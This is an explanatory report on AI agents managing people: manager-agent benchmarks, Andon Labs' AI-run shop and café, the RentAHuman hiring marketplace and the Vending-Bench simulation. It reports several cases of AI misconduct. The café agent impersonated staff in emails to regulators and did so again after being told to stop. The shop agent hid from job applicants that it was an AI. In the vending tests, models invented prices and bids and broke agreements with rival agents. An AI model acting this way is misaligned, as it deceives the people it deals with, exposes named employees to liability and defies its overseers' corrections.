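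All three experiments deliberately separated the manager's conduct from its identity. This is a good way to study prejudice against machines, but it leaves out most of what gig workers complained about. Drivers objected to hidden destinations and unexplained pay cuts, which they would have disliked just as much from a human dispatcher.

### A copy of a real manager

Some managers have begun to use AI copies of themselves, trained on their messages and past decisions. *When Your Boss Is an AI Bot* (Hu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) calls these "manager clone agents." A clone might attend a meeting in the manager's place or answer a worker's question in the manager's style. It therefore acts with the authority of a known person, unlike the anonymous algorithm in the coffee-shop study.

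The researchers held six two-hour workshops to find out what people expected of clones. The participants, 13 managers and 10 workers, invented stories about future workplaces and discussed them. They imagined clones standing in for managers, passing information between levels of the organisation, doing routine tasks and extending a manager's guidance to more people. Both managers and workers worried about who would be accountable and whether they would become replaceable. They also feared losing informal contact and not knowing whether a message was authentic.

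Nobody in the workshops worked under a clone, so these are forecasts, with the same weakness as the British survey. They can still help researchers choose what to measure. A worker might prefer a clone to a stranger's algorithm because the clone knows the team, or might take it as a sign that the boss didn't care enough to come. An experiment that measured only whether people liked AI would not distinguish between these reactions.

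### How well can an AI run a project?

The manager-agent proposal by Masters and colleagues came with a simulator for testing competence. It represents a project as a graph, where each point is a task and an arrow from one task to another means the first must finish before the second can start. The simulator also tracks the workers and their skills, the messages they send, the documents they produce, and how much the client cares about aims such as speed and quality.

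Clients can change their minds halfway, which makes planning harder. In the legal projects, governance, compliance and quality together start with 80 percent of the weight, and speed and cost with 20 percent. Suppose a careful manager scores 0.7 on the first three aims and 0.3 on the other two, while a hasty one scores 0.4 and 0.9. The careful manager wins, by 0.62 to 0.50:

- Careful: 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.62
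- Hasty: 0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.50

If the client then gets into a hurry and gives speed and cost 60 percent of the weight, the hasty manager wins by 0.70 to 0.46. A change in the client's priorities can therefore make a good plan the wrong one, even if nobody made a mistake.

The 20 test projects included launching an airline route, recalling a product and applying for a banking licence. The teams mixed AI workers with simulated humans, some of whom joined or left partway through. Masters and colleagues ran each project five times with three kinds of manager, all based on GPT-5. The first had to use actions picked at random, the second reasoned about what to do at each step, and the third assigned every task at the start and then left the team alone.

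| Manager | Goal achieved (0 to 1) | Constraints respected (0 to 1) | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random actions | 0.14 | 0.43 | 2.7 hours, but finished none of its tasks |
| Reasoned step by step | 0.31 | 0.59 | 46.9 hours |
| Assigned everything at the start | 0.50 | 0.48 | Much faster than step by step in 16 of 20 projects |

The goal score measures how many of the promised results the team delivered, weighted by importance. The constraint score falls to zero if the team breaks a hard rule, and otherwise drops with each lesser violation, such as a missed deadline or sign-off.

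The manager that did the least after the start achieved the most. The step-by-step manager completed 80 percent of the tasks on its list but achieved less than a third of the goal, which suggests that many of those tasks didn't matter much to the client. It also lost time whenever later tasks had to wait for a human. But its supervision helped somewhat, especially in contract negotiations and other projects with a lot of paperwork, where it kept to the constraints better.

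The test may have exaggerated the drawbacks of supervision because each run ended after 100 management actions. A manager that used many of them to split and refine tasks could reach the limit before the team had finished. AI models also graded much of the output, and nobody checked whether real clients would have agreed with the grades.

Management style can change between models. Across the runs, GPT-5 split tasks 217 times, while GPT-4.1, an older model, did so 15 times. GPT-4.1 sent more than twice as many messages as GPT-5 and made many more status checks. GPT-5 achieved more of the goal, but it was no better at respecting constraints or dealing with the client. Both models date from 2025, so the scores don't show what current models can do.

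### Tests from 2026

Some of the pattern still held in *AOS-Bench* (2026), which gave five AI systems a stream or a batch of computing tasks to manage in a shared workspace. Most of the available gain came from running tasks at the same time. Adjusting the workload along the way had no measurable advantage over a fixed limit on how many tasks ran at once. This closely resembles the success of assigning everything at the start, though computing jobs are easier to run side by side than the parts of a contract negotiation.

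*ClawArena-Team* (2026) separates management skill from general ability more cleanly. Every model directs the same fixed pool of AI workers across 41 scenarios, and it has to delegate because it can't see some of the material itself. The score is the correctness of the work multiplied by a measure of how well the manager gave each worker suitable material and no more access than it needed. Perfectly correct work therefore gets only half marks if that measure is 0.5. The test also changes the facts partway through, so early answers can become wrong.

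Cooperative workers can make a manager look better than it is. In the simulated hierarchies of *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (2026), workers based on the Claude and Grok models cooperated fully under every manager tested. Workers based on Qwen cooperated 91 to 95 percent of the time, and the manager again made little difference. The manager did affect the size of contributions, with Claude workers giving about 20 tokens to the common pot under a Claude or Grok manager but only 10 under a Qwen manager. If replacing one group of AI workers with another changes the results this much, a manager that does well with AI workers may not do well with people.

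None of the five scores in the simulator built by Masters and colleagues measures how the workers fare, so a manager could score well while exhausting them. *Tradeoffs between objective outcomes and human enjoyment of work* (2026) does include workers' enjoyment. People and 21 language models acted as managers and assigned projects either to an AI or to a human worker. The managers knew how accurate each would be and how much the human would enjoy the work, and sometimes the AI was better at a task the human liked. But real managers have to find out what workers enjoy, and workers who need the job may not tell them.

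### People who need the job

Nobody in these experiments depended on the AI manager for a living. A Mechanical Turk worker could lose at most $1.30, and the researchers later paid the bonus to serious workers who had been wrongly refused it. Dong and colleagues see the short, anonymous work as an advantage because participants can criticise a manager without fear. But this also means the experiment can't show what people put up with when they are afraid. Dong and colleagues caution that their results may not apply to ride-hailing drivers or office workers.

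Fifteen minutes is also too short to learn how a boss behaves. Over several months, people may get used to an AI manager, or small grievances may build up until they leave. Workers also need time and more than one verdict to experiment with tactics. Kejo, the Jakarta driver who retrained his app, went days without work before it began sending him passengers.

Participants who first meet an AI manager in an experiment also can't feel some of the losses that longer experience exposes, because they have no existing working relationships to lose. The workers Lee and colleagues interviewed had used their systems for at least three months. Where software directed the work, they had lost some of the contact with other people through which they had negotiated and learned their jobs.

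A more convincing study would randomly assign employees to human or AI managers for several months, give both kinds real power over hours and pay, and follow the people who quit. The closest example that Dong and colleagues cite compared human and AI management on two existing production lines. It involved real work, but employees weren't randomly assigned, so differences between the lines could have affected the result.

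## What happened when an AI agent managed employees in a shop and a café?

Andon Labs, a startup that tests AI agents by having them run small businesses, has come fairly close to running the missing experiment. In 2026 its agents hired people in San Francisco and Stockholm and managed them for months, with real control over shifts and pay. The two businesses had only a handful of workers and no comparison group under a human manager, so the trials can't show how AI bosses behave in general. They are still a rare record of how an AI boss behaves when nobody has written its rules in advance.

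Andon Market opened on 1 April in Cow Hollow, a San Francisco neighbourhood. The lab signed a three-year lease, gave an agent called Luna $100,000, a corporate card and internet access, and told it to make a profit. According to The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human*, Luna ran on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. Luna designed the brand, chose the stock, set the prices and opening hours, and commissioned a mural. Customers talked to it on a corded phone in the shop.

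Luna had wide powers over employees. In Andon Labs' *On Running a Real Business*, a post Luna wrote 13 days after the shop opened, it listed hiring among the things it controlled, along with the bank account, stock records, email and phone system. Lukas Petersson, who founded the lab with Axel Backlund, said Luna had "full autonomy" apart from signing the lease. This is a slight overstatement, since Moneywise also reports that the lab's staff approved significant purchases.

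### Hiring by phone

Luna advertised on the job site Indeed and invited 20 candidates to phone interviews. The calls lasted five to 15 minutes, and some applicants got an offer during the call. Petersson told Good Morning America that a few offers came after about three minutes. Luna also turned down people with strong CVs in computer science because they had never worked in retail. The founders thought some of these candidates would have been a good fit but did not intervene. Asking for retail experience is sensible when hiring for a shop, but three minutes is too short to find out whether somebody is reliable, and reliability later became the shop's main problem with its staff.

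Luna sometimes told applicants that it was an AI only if they asked. It explained that this was "not something I'd lead with in a job listing," because it would confuse candidates and put good ones off. Like Uber when it hid destinations from drivers, Luna held back a fact because workers might act on it. An applicant has more chance than a driver to discover the fact before committing. Felix Johnson, one of the first people Luna hired, told NBC News that he had been wary of the advertisement because Indeed has a lot of AI scams. After the interview he was "quite impressed, a little jarred and very surprised" that an AI had hired him.

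### Lost rotas and approved holidays

The day after the opening, Luna lost track of the staff rota and emailed every employee to ask someone to come in. One agreed, according to Método Viral's *AI opens store and hires employees all by itself*. Some of Luna's other mistakes did not affect the staff. For example, it ordered 1,000 toilet-seat covers for their bathroom and put the 999 spares on sale.

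A failure in June affected them more directly. John Torous and Jill Noorily, who work in digital psychiatry at Beth Israel Deaconess hospital, tried to buy two mugs while Luna was offline. The employee on duty could not take cash or a card because nobody had authorised it. The visitors then exchanged emails with Luna for about two weeks. Some of the emails contained payment links that didn't work, and the mugs arrived broken. Gig apps deliberately restrict what workers can do, but Luna's employee was just as restricted apparently because nobody had thought about what should happen when the manager was unavailable.

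Luna could also see the shop through its security cameras, and it tightened the rules on staff phones because of what it saw. OECD's *AI Store Manager Lies, Surveils Workers, and Makes Erroneous Decisions* (2026), an entry in a public monitor of AI incidents, treats the surveillance as a direct harm to the workers. The phone rule is unremarkable, since many human managers check cameras and restrict phones. But it is odd that Luna had cameras and a rule about phones, yet did so little about people who arrived late.

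In their first four months, Luna and Mona, the agent in charge of the Stockholm café, approved all 26 of their employees' requests for time off. Seven of the requests came with less than 48 hours' notice and led to closures, according to LobsterBlog's *The Leniency Was the Leash* (2026), which summarises a post by the lab. The agents also forgave all 27 late arrivals, with replies such as "no worries." They paid above the market rate and raised their offers when people asked for more. Luna also offered to send an employee money through the payment app Venmo, although it had no account.

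This kind of generosity can hurt employees. One employee asked to work every day in May to save for a car, and Luna agreed. LobsterBlog says this broke California's labour law, while The Hustle's *What happens when your AI boss is kinda dumb?* says Luna nearly broke it. TechFeed, a Japanese site summarising reporting by The Decoder, explains that employees in California can be entitled to extra pay for working seven days in a row. Rules on rest and overtime protect even workers who would willingly give them up, so a manager who approves every request will eventually break those rules. Luna later wrote that it had been "optimizing for feeling like a good employer rather than being one." This describes the mistake well, but a model can produce a convincing explanation afterward whether or not it matches what happened inside the software.

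### Late for 17 of 23 shifts

In the summer, Luna recommended dismissing one of its employees. *Claude Was Put in Charge of Human Workers—and Fired One* (Perrigo, 2026) reported the case in TIME on 14 August, the day the lab published its own account. The lab believes this was the first time an AI boss had fired a human employee. That depends on what counts as an AI boss, since platforms had been automatically closing workers' accounts for years. Luna differed in that it wrote the policy itself and weighed one person's record against it.

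The policy was in a staff handbook that Luna had written six days before making the hire. Three unexcused late arrivals within 30 days would bring a formal warning, and further lateness would mean dismissal. The employee was late for 17 of 23 shifts. The shop opened 68 minutes late on one of those shifts, when nobody else was working. The employee had also bought snacks on the company card, ignored instructions and left the shop floor without permission.

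Luna formally recorded only six of the 17 late arrivals. The employee was late for 17 of 23 shifts, or about three in every four. Even if those shifts were spread evenly from April to July, four would fit into three weeks, so the employee was probably due a warning within the first month. A few lines of ordinary code would have caught this. Luna had a written rule and didn't apply it, whereas the Bologna court had faulted Deliveroo's software for applying its rule too rigidly.

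The lab blames Luna's memory. An AI agent works from a limited amount of text at a time and has to look up older documents in storage. By the summer, the handbook was no longer in the text Luna was working from, and nothing in its daily routine prompted it to look up the rule. The lab sees this as typical of current agents, which follow direct instructions well but are poor at retaining knowledge over long periods and at acting without being asked.

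A member of the lab's staff eventually asked Luna to search its memory for the handbook and the grounds for dismissal, and to consider whether the employee was still a good fit. Luna found the rule but proposed only a warning. The staff member then pointed out that the employee had already had several formal conversations, including a written warning. Luna reviewed the full record and recommended dismissal, citing the lateness, the card purchases, the ignored instructions and general unreliability. It also offered the alternative of a final written warning with a two-week improvement plan.

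People at the lab reviewed the recommendation and carried it out. Luna had advised that the news should come in a conversation, so a human held it. (Whether a review like this is an adequate safeguard is a separate matter.)

Accounts differ on how far the lab steered the result. LobsterBlog claims that Luna agreed only after the staff member had made clear that dismissal was the desired outcome. In Scottish Legal News' milder version, *And finally… misanthropic*, the staff member told Luna about the earlier warnings. If that is right, Luna's change of mind was reasonable, because the handbook says that a late employee should first get a warning and should be dismissed if the lateness continues. But asking a model to look up the grounds for dismissal is a strong hint, and the lab didn't test what Luna would have recommended after a neutral question about how the staff were doing.

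It is also unclear who issued the warnings. The Next Web reports that Luna had spent months giving progressive warnings and arranging extra training. That is hard to reconcile with the lab's earlier finding that none of the 27 late arrivals led to a warning, unless the warnings came after the lab finished counting.

Petersson thought a human boss would probably have fired the employee much sooner. In a blog post quoted in The Star's *A real-life Terminator* (2026), the lab cautioned that the dismissal was "a single event" in which it had to remind Luna to act, but added that it hadn't been sure current models would make such a decision at all.

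### Would another model have fired the same person?

Andon Labs then replayed the case three times with each of seven AI models. Four recommended dismissal every time. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra never did, and the lab did not explain why. In the lab's view, the more capable models chose dismissal more consistently.

Three runs per model are enough to show that willingness to dismiss the employee is not unique to Luna. A model that recommends dismissal half the time has a one in eight chance of doing so in all three runs. If all seven models were like that, the chance of four or more recommending dismissal every time would be less than 1 percent. But three runs are too few to compare one model with another. A model that recommends dismissal half the time also has a one in eight chance of never recommending it in three runs, so Terra may be less unusual than it looks.

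After someone on X predicted that GPT-4o wouldn't fire anybody, the lab tested that older OpenAI model too. It chose dismissal in only 20 percent of runs. GPT-4o was notorious for sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users and flatter them, and TechFeed notes that the result fits this reputation but doesn't prove a connection. It isn't obvious which decision sycophancy would favor, however, because deferring to the employee would mean keeping them on, while deferring to the lab, which had just raised the subject of dismissal, would mean letting them go.

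The replays also tested a different skill from the one that failed in the shop. Each model was given the case and asked to decide it, whereas Luna for months didn't treat the lateness as something that needed a decision.

The lab ran a similar comparison on hiring. When Luna looked for a replacement, one applicant had several worrying signs, including a long string of previous jobs. The lab put the application to the seven models, again with three runs each:

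| Stage | What the models recommended |
|---|---|
| Reading the application | Hiring, in 21 of 21 runs |
| After a reminder of how the dismissed employee had behaved | Checking references first, in 18 of 21 runs |
| After a paid trial shift, with no referee reached | Hiring, in 17 of 21 runs |

The models treated the many jobs as a sign of broad experience. Luna acted as most of the replays did. It failed to reach any of the referees but still gave the applicant a paid trial shift and recommended hiring them. The lab then required at least one confirmed reference, and the applicant wasn't hired because there was none.

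The trial shift gave the models some reason to recommend the applicant, but one good shift is little evidence of whether a person will turn up on time for the next 20, which is what the references were for. The models could recognise this when the lab reminded them of the last employee, and most still dropped the requirement for references once it became inconvenient. The dismissal therefore looks less like a sign of strictness, since the models favoured dismissal when given a list of offences but also favoured hiring when given a willing applicant.

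Models differ in how often they side with employees. In another set of tests, the lab presented conflicts between an employee's interests and those of the business. GLM 5.2, a Chinese model, sided with the employee 63 percent of the time, while OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sided with the business 74 percent of the time. A deployer could therefore change how its AI manager handles such conflicts overnight by switching models, without changing the handbook. Luna's own model may have changed between April and August. The Next Web names it as Sonnet 4.6 and TechFeed as the newer Opus 4.8, though one of the reports could be wrong.

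### Mona's café

The Stockholm café opened on 18 April under the management of Mona, an agent that ran on Google's Gemini. Petersson wrote in *Andon Labs deploys AI agent to autonomously run a café in Stockholm* that the lab wanted to repeat the San Francisco experiment and "add European bureaucracy." Mona applied for the food permits, found a coffee supplier, set the menu prices and kept the accounts. When it needed a barista, it advertised the job, read the CVs, interviewed candidates by phone and made the offers.

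By Petersson's account in Fortune (2026), the café passed a labour inspection. That is notable because Sweden regulates work more tightly than the United States. An inspection is a better check than the lab's own opinion, but it shows little about whether Mona could follow employment law unaided, because Andon Labs was the legal employer and its staff were watching.

One of the baristas described problems that an inspector might easily miss. He told AFP, in a report carried by Nova News' *Can AI chatbot Mona run a coffee shop?*, that Mona messaged him at all hours of the night, forgot his holiday requests and regularly asked him to pay for the café's purchases himself. His account makes Mona's record of approving every request for time off less reassuring, because approving a request is easy for an agent and helps the barista only if Mona still has the approval when it draws up the rota.

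Gig workers often complain about paying for their own supplies, such as the petrol drivers buy. A barista on a decent wage who can expect the money back is in a much better position than an Uber driver, but he is still lending money to his employer. Mona's night-time messages are a new version of being constantly on call. Software will keep sending messages after midnight unless somebody sets it not to, and a message from the boss is harder to ignore than an alert about surge pricing.

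Mona's purchases became a running joke. It bought 120 eggs for a café with no stove, then suggested cooking them in the high-speed oven until the staff pointed out that they would probably explode. It also ordered 22.5 kilograms of canned tomatoes for sandwiches that needed fresh ones. The baristas displayed the strangest items on a shelf in view of customers and called it the "Hall of Shame," as Willison (2026) recounts from the lab's post. Few employees could mock a human manager this publicly without risking their jobs.

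More seriously, Mona emailed the alcohol licensing department under the names of Andon Labs employees, reasoning that officials would answer a human faster. The lab told it to stop, but it did so again under a different colleague's name, according to PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed*. An employee whose name is on a licence application could have to answer for statements they never made. A ride-hailing app's pricing or matching software could not have impersonated an employee in this way.

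### What the workers stood to lose

Accounts of what it was like to work for Luna differ sharply. In Pirate Wires' *The first human fired by AI* (2026), a part-time employee who had been there since the opening called it "the easiest job I've ever had" and his manager "a damn near non-entity." The dismissal didn't unsettle him, because he had found his former colleague unreliable and strange to work with. He worried more that the shop wasn't making money. But Ynet's *לראשונה* (2026), an Israeli news report, mentions other workers who called working under an AI agent nauseating and disgusting. Luna had hired only three people before the dismissal, too few for an average of these views to be meaningful.

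The workers also had protection that gig workers lack. Andon Labs formally employed all of them, with guaranteed pay and full legal rights, so that in its words "no one's livelihood depends on an AI's judgment alone." The lab said it would have stepped in if Mona had offered a poor salary. According to Ynet's *AI agent put in charge of human workers*, the lab also said that people overrule Luna only when a decision is illegal or unethical. These guarantees kept the trial humane, but they also removed much of what makes a bad boss frightening. A barista can laugh about the eggs when they know that people at the lab will correct a serious mistake. Workers could still lose their jobs despite the guaranteed pay, as the dismissed employee did.

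Press attention probably made the trial gentler still. Reporters interviewed the staff, customers came because an AI was in charge, and the lab had good reason to avoid a scandal. The lab also supplied most of the evidence, including the records of lateness and the replays. Its willingness to publish its agents' foolish mistakes makes its account more credible, but finding such failures is its business. The dismissed employee is unnamed, and the account of the dismissal comes from the lab and one colleague.

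The leniency also cost money. By LobsterBlog's figures, the shop had $61,186 left in mid-August, so it had lost $38,814 in about five months. The Hustle reports it "down $62k" after four months, probably confusing the money left with the money lost. At the $7,500 a month The Hustle reports, rent alone would come to $37,500 over five months. Either sales covered nearly all the other costs, or the lab paid some of them, such as wages, from another account, in which case the shop lost more than its balance suggests. The lab never expected the shop to make a profit. An owner who needed one would have had less patience with closures at short notice, and might have chosen a model that favors the business.

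The café was spending money faster. It drew 50 to 80 customers a day, but AP's *The barista is human* (2026) reported in May that it had made just over $5,700 in sales since opening and had less than $5,000 left of a budget of more than $21,000. Sales of about $240 a day had to cover ingredients, rent and wages, though some of the budget had presumably gone on setup. These figures are from May and August, too early to show whether either business could last to the end of the year without more money from the lab.

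## What happens on marketplaces where AI agents hire people?

Luna and Mona's workers had employment contracts, guaranteed pay and a lab that would step in if something went badly wrong. On RentAHuman, a marketplace that opened in February 2026, an AI agent can hire a stranger for a single errand, and the worker has none of those protections. Software engineer Alexander Liteplo built the marketplace with his cofounder, Patricia Tani. Ars Technica's *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman* (2026) compares it to a bare-bones version of Fiverr or Upwork.

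On RentAHuman, people who want work create a profile with their skills, location and rates. Anybody who needs something done posts a task, which the site calls a "bounty", with a budget and a description of the proof the worker must send back. The poster chooses among the people who apply, or searches the profiles and books someone directly. According to the site's *Hire humans for any task*, the poster pays into escrow in advance, and the worker gets the money once the poster approves the proof.

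A poster can do all this on the website or connect an AI agent to the site. The agent can connect through an API, which accepts commands from any program that has a key, or through MCP (Model Context Protocol), a standard way of giving AI models access to outside tools. Either lets the agent search for workers, post tasks and follow up on them without opening a browser. *La inteligencia artificial llevaba años amenazando con quitarnos el trabajo* (Parolari, 2026) points out that the site's documentation also allows for a person to approve the payments.

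Most of the errands are small. JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026) describes errands such as checking that a shop address exists, filming an hour of ordinary life and watering a tree that looks dry.

### The first 303 tasks

*Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (Mehta and Deshkumar, 2026) analysed all 303 tasks that were publicly visible on 20 February, about two weeks after the launch. One task can have places for many workers, and a request to follow a social media page might have 500. The median price was $25 per worker, excluding two joke offers of about $1 million, and more than a third of the tasks paid less than $10.

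| In the first two weeks | Number |
|---|---|
| Registered workers, according to the site | 539,000 |
| Tasks | 303 |
| Places on those tasks | 12,049 |
| Applications | 50,953 in the text, 29,953 in a table |
| Places filled | 295 |

More than 97 of every 100 places on these tasks were empty, although Mehta and Deshkumar write that 97.4 percent of the tasks were filled or partly filled. Their figure can't be right, because they also list 168 of the 303 tasks as still open. They got it by dividing 295 by 303, but they explain that 194 of the 295 belonged to just nine tasks, so 295 must be the number of places filled. Dividing 295 by the 12,049 places gives a fill rate of 2.4 percent. Another of their tables puts the rate at 0.8 percent, so the exact rate is uncertain.

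The lower number of applications is probably correct, since it is the sum of the figures for each way of posting. That is about 100 applications for every filled place. Some applicants may have got work later, because most of the tasks were still open.

The homepage at the time advertised "12,049 total bounties", exactly the number of places on the 303 tasks. The site was probably counting each place as a task, which made it appear to have about 40 times as many tasks as it did. Mehta and Deshkumar suggest instead that the figure covered the site's whole history, but the exact match would then be a strange coincidence.

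Of the 37 tasks marked as completed, 35 had no filled places. Mehta and Deshkumar suspect that posters were getting work without paying for it, and one of the two researchers tested this with a task that asked workers to follow an Instagram page. The researcher followed the page and sent a screenshot with the application, but the poster never accepted it or paid. Escrow doesn't protect a worker who does the job as part of applying for it. One trial can't show how common this was, and the posters of the 35 tasks may also have closed tasks that nobody had done, or paid people outside the site.

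### Was the employer an AI?

Ninety-nine of the tasks (32.7 percent) came through software, 52 by API and 47 by MCP, but people may have decided to post many of them. Someone with a list of 20 errands can write a short script that posts them all through the API, and an agent connected by MCP may need its user's approval at every step. Agents may also have posted some of the other tasks, because an agent that operates a web browser looks like an ordinary visitor to the site. Mehta and Deshkumar call their 32.7 percent a lower bound, which is fair for automated posting but not for AI agents acting on their own.

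The timing of posts is some evidence of automation. About 42 percent of consecutive software posts came less than a minute apart, compared with 17 percent on the website, and one account posted 20 tasks with a typical gap of 28 seconds. But a simple script without AI could post just as quickly. Stronger evidence comes from one set of tasks that told workers to send their results to a web address that would have connected them only to their own computers. Software probably wrote those posts, and apparently nobody read them before they went up.

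Other posts at least sounded as if an AI had written them. An account called Bubo Dangerson offered $90 for the design of a robot shell, explaining, "I need a body." Another, called Clawdia, wanted somebody to bring a cold soft drink to a man outside a venue in Barcelona at exactly 19:30. A person could have written either post as a joke.

Workers had even less information than the researchers about who was posting tasks. Each task carried a label for the type of poster, and 300 of the 303 were labelled "human", including all 99 posted through software.

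The labels had become more varied by 31 May, when YeckehZaare collected another 779 tasks for *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings* (2026). Of these, 676 had a human label, 72 an agent or bot label and 31 the label "other". The 9 percent with an agent or bot label isn't comparable with February's AI share of 33 percent, which was based on how tasks were posted. By label, February's share would have been zero. Users or the site choose the labels, and outsiders can't verify them.

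Liteplo told Pérez Colomé (2026), in *Hire a human*, that most listings come from "humans who run or use agents." In October, Peter Weiler, a Hungarian artist who wanted to try the site, paid someone $70 to stand in a Budapest square for two hours with a sign that read "An AI hired me for this job."

### What the tasks ask for

YeckehZaare studied what workers must do or reveal to show that they have finished a job. About 37 percent of the 779 tasks required a photo, 31 percent proof of identity and 24 percent use of a personal account. Nearly a fifth involved work or checks on separate occasions. An Uber driver's phone records the trip automatically, but workers on these marketplaces have to produce the evidence themselves, and they can't tell from the advertised price how much the poster will want.

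Of the tasks with an agent or bot label, 75 percent required the worker to do something in the physical world, compared with 45 percent of those with a human label. This makes sense, since agents are less able than people to do physical tasks themselves. But the 72 tasks came from only 20 named posters, and 30 of the tasks were field research, so YeckehZaare is right to treat the differences between the two groups as hypotheses to test on new data.

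Some of the February tasks were abusive, including fraud and impersonation. Mehta and Deshkumar's totals are inconsistent here too, with 35 tasks across their categories and 51 in their screening test, so the share was between 12 and 17 percent. Their broad definition included phone calls to ask a public library about its opening hours. Earlier research that they cite found abuse in about 30 percent of jobs on Freelancer.com, an ordinary marketplace, and people posted some of RentAHuman's worst tasks by hand. AI agents therefore don't seem to have made this marketplace unusually abusive. A worker who sees only one errand may still be unable to tell what it is for, which matters both for deciding who would be liable and for noticing when someone has split a harmful goal into innocent-looking pieces.

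Seven simple rules, based on features such as keywords and the number of places, would have caught all 51 abusive tasks with one false alarm. Mehta and Deshkumar wrote the rules after labelling the same tasks, so the rules would surely do worse on new ones. Still, the site could have removed the most blatant posts with little effort, but some stayed up for as long as their posters wanted.

### Two days without pay

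In the site's first weeks, WIRED reporter Reece Rogers offered to work for $5 an hour. No agent contacted him, according to The Decoder's *Journalist rents out his body to AI agents and earns nothing*, so he began to apply for tasks. He applied for one that paid $10 to listen to a podcast and tweet about it, but never heard back. An agent called Adi then offered him $110 to take flowers and marketing material to Anthropic's office on behalf of an AI startup. When he hesitated, it sent him ten messages in 24 hours and also emailed him.

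Rogers's last attempt was a job putting up flyers for 50 cents each. He took a taxi to collect them, and the contact changed the meeting place during the ride. When he arrived, the flyers weren't ready and he was told to return that afternoon. He earned nothing in two days, and every task he tried was advertising for an AI startup. Wilkins reports in Futurism that Rogers called the site "an extension of the circular AI hype machine."

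Adi's messages resemble the ones Mona sent its barista at night. The flyer job failed in a more familiar way. Rogers's experience is a single case from the site's first weeks, and other people have been paid. Someone in Porto earned €9 for walking in circles outside the city hall for ten minutes and recording a video, with no reason given in the listing. Parolari mentions other users who received hardly any offers or had trouble getting paid.

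A marketplace's own rules can exclude people before any AI agent can consider hiring them. When the lawyer who wrote JURIST's commentary signed up from Iran, the site told him that bounties weren't available in his country. Sanctions are the obvious explanation, but the site cited no law.

### Profiles and paid work in late 2026

RentAHuman's homepage showed more than 787,000 profiles at the start of December. The site had reported 539,000 within two weeks of its launch and 776,000 by July, so growth has almost stopped. The homepage doesn't list the number of paid jobs. It is also aimed at human customers as much as AI agents, and suggests jobs such as putting a sign on a busy corner or testing an app. Customers can choose a worker themselves or let their AI agent "make the match."

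A profile is easy to create and doesn't show whether its owner still wants work. In February the median task had 29 applications. In the data YeckehZaare collected in May, 375 of the 779 tasks showed no applications, even though the site had hundreds of thousands of profiles. Posters had already cancelled 404 of the tasks, some perhaps before anyone had time to apply, but many of the people who signed up in the first rush have probably stopped looking.

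The company's revenue is also a poor measure of work. On *RentAHuman*, a page from Y Combinator, a startup investor that backs the company, Liteplo claims $20,000 in monthly recurring revenue within two weeks. If all 295 places filled by 20 February had paid the median of $25, workers would have earned $7,375 in total. A commission on that would fall far short of $20,000, so most of the money must have come from something else, such as direct bookings, which the February data leave out, or fees not tied to finished tasks.

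The company, a team of three, says it now runs data collection for AI and robotics firms and is experimenting with an AI-managed laundromat. Its direct rivals have hardly any business. YeckehZaare found one listing on Human Pages in May and none on GoHireHumans. In August, Human Pages had no open listings and GoHireHumans had four.

Agents can also hire people without a special marketplace. Luna found its staff on Indeed. Fortune reported in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (2026) that OpenAI had opened its personal agents, called Dots, to subscribers paying $20 a month. Dots can browse the web, send email and make purchases through accounts that the user connects, which is roughly what an agent needs to book a cleaner or a courier. This greatly increases the number of possible employers, but no one has yet counted how many people such agents have hired. A worker booked this way might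 see only the customer's name, and a study like Mehta and Deshkumar's would record the job as posted by hand.

### How it compares with Mechanical Turk

Amazon Mechanical Turk has let programs send tasks to people through an API since 2005. Mary Gray and Siddharth Suri named this kind of labour "ghost work" in their 2019 book of that title, because it is hidden behind products that appear automatic. A website might seem to recognise an offensive photo instantly when a person has looked at it.

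RentAHuman advertises higher pay than Mechanical Turk, but an applicant probably won't get the job. Hara, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *A Data-Driven Analysis of Workers' Earnings on Amazon Mechanical Turk*, found a median of about $2 an hour, while the Budapest sign-holder made $35 an hour before travel. At 100 applications per filled place, a $25 task pays about 25 cents per application. Even that overstates the pay, because most of the filled places were on a few tasks, mainly social media campaigns that typically paid around a dollar.

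Workers on both sites spend unpaid time searching for tasks and risk having their finished work refused. On Mechanical Turk, a worker whose task is refused usually loses a few minutes of work. Physical errands also require travel, and Rogers had paid for a taxi before he handled any flyers. Mechanical Turk tends to have a steady supply of small tasks, so a worker who loses one can start another straight away.

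Neither Mechanical Turk nor RentAHuman tells workers much about who they are working for. Mechanical Turk workers dealt with this by rating employers on Turkopticon, but ratings work only if a bad employer keeps the same name. The RentAHuman account that posted 20 tasks in quick succession used three names, "User", "Claude" and "AnalogLabor". If "Claude" had failed to pay a worker, that worker could not have known to avoid "AnalogLabor", or known whether either was an AI.

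## What changes when the boss pursues a goal?

People at Uber decided to hide passengers' destinations, and people at DoorDash decided to hide part of the larger tips. The software only applied those rules. An AI agent gets a goal from its deployer, such as making a profit, and works out many of the rules itself. To predict what an agent will do, we therefore need to know why platforms did these things, as well as what they did, and whether an agent with a goal would have the same reason.

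Four patterns recur in gig work. Platforms withhold information, monitor workers closely, and pressure them on whatever is measured, and pay may be drifting toward the least each worker will accept. The best evidence on how AI agents behave when profit is their only goal comes from a simulation in which they run a vending machine with no staff.

### A year of selling soft drinks

In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, an agent runs a vending machine for a simulated year. It starts with $500, finds suppliers, negotiates by email, sets prices and handles complaints. Its instructions tell it to do whatever it takes to finish with as much money as possible. In the Arena version, several agents run machines at the same location and can email each other.

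The suppliers are the closest thing to workers, because the agent needs something from them and gains by paying less for it. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that all three models lied to suppliers. The lab excludes ordinary forgetting by counting a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in the text the model was working from, or if the model's reasoning showed that it had made the figure up.

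In one run, Claude Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 for a soda. When the supplier refused to lower the price to $1.00, Opus 5.5 told a competing supplier that it currently paid $1.00. The competitor matched the invented price. In another run, Opus 5.5 multiplied the prices it had really paid by about 0.79 and presented the results as months of price history with a supplier it had used for three weeks.

Its predecessor, Opus 5, invented supplier bids too, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*. Opus 5 also broke agreements with rival agents and ignored complaints that should have led to refunds.

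| Model | Average final balance | Lies to suppliers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | None found |
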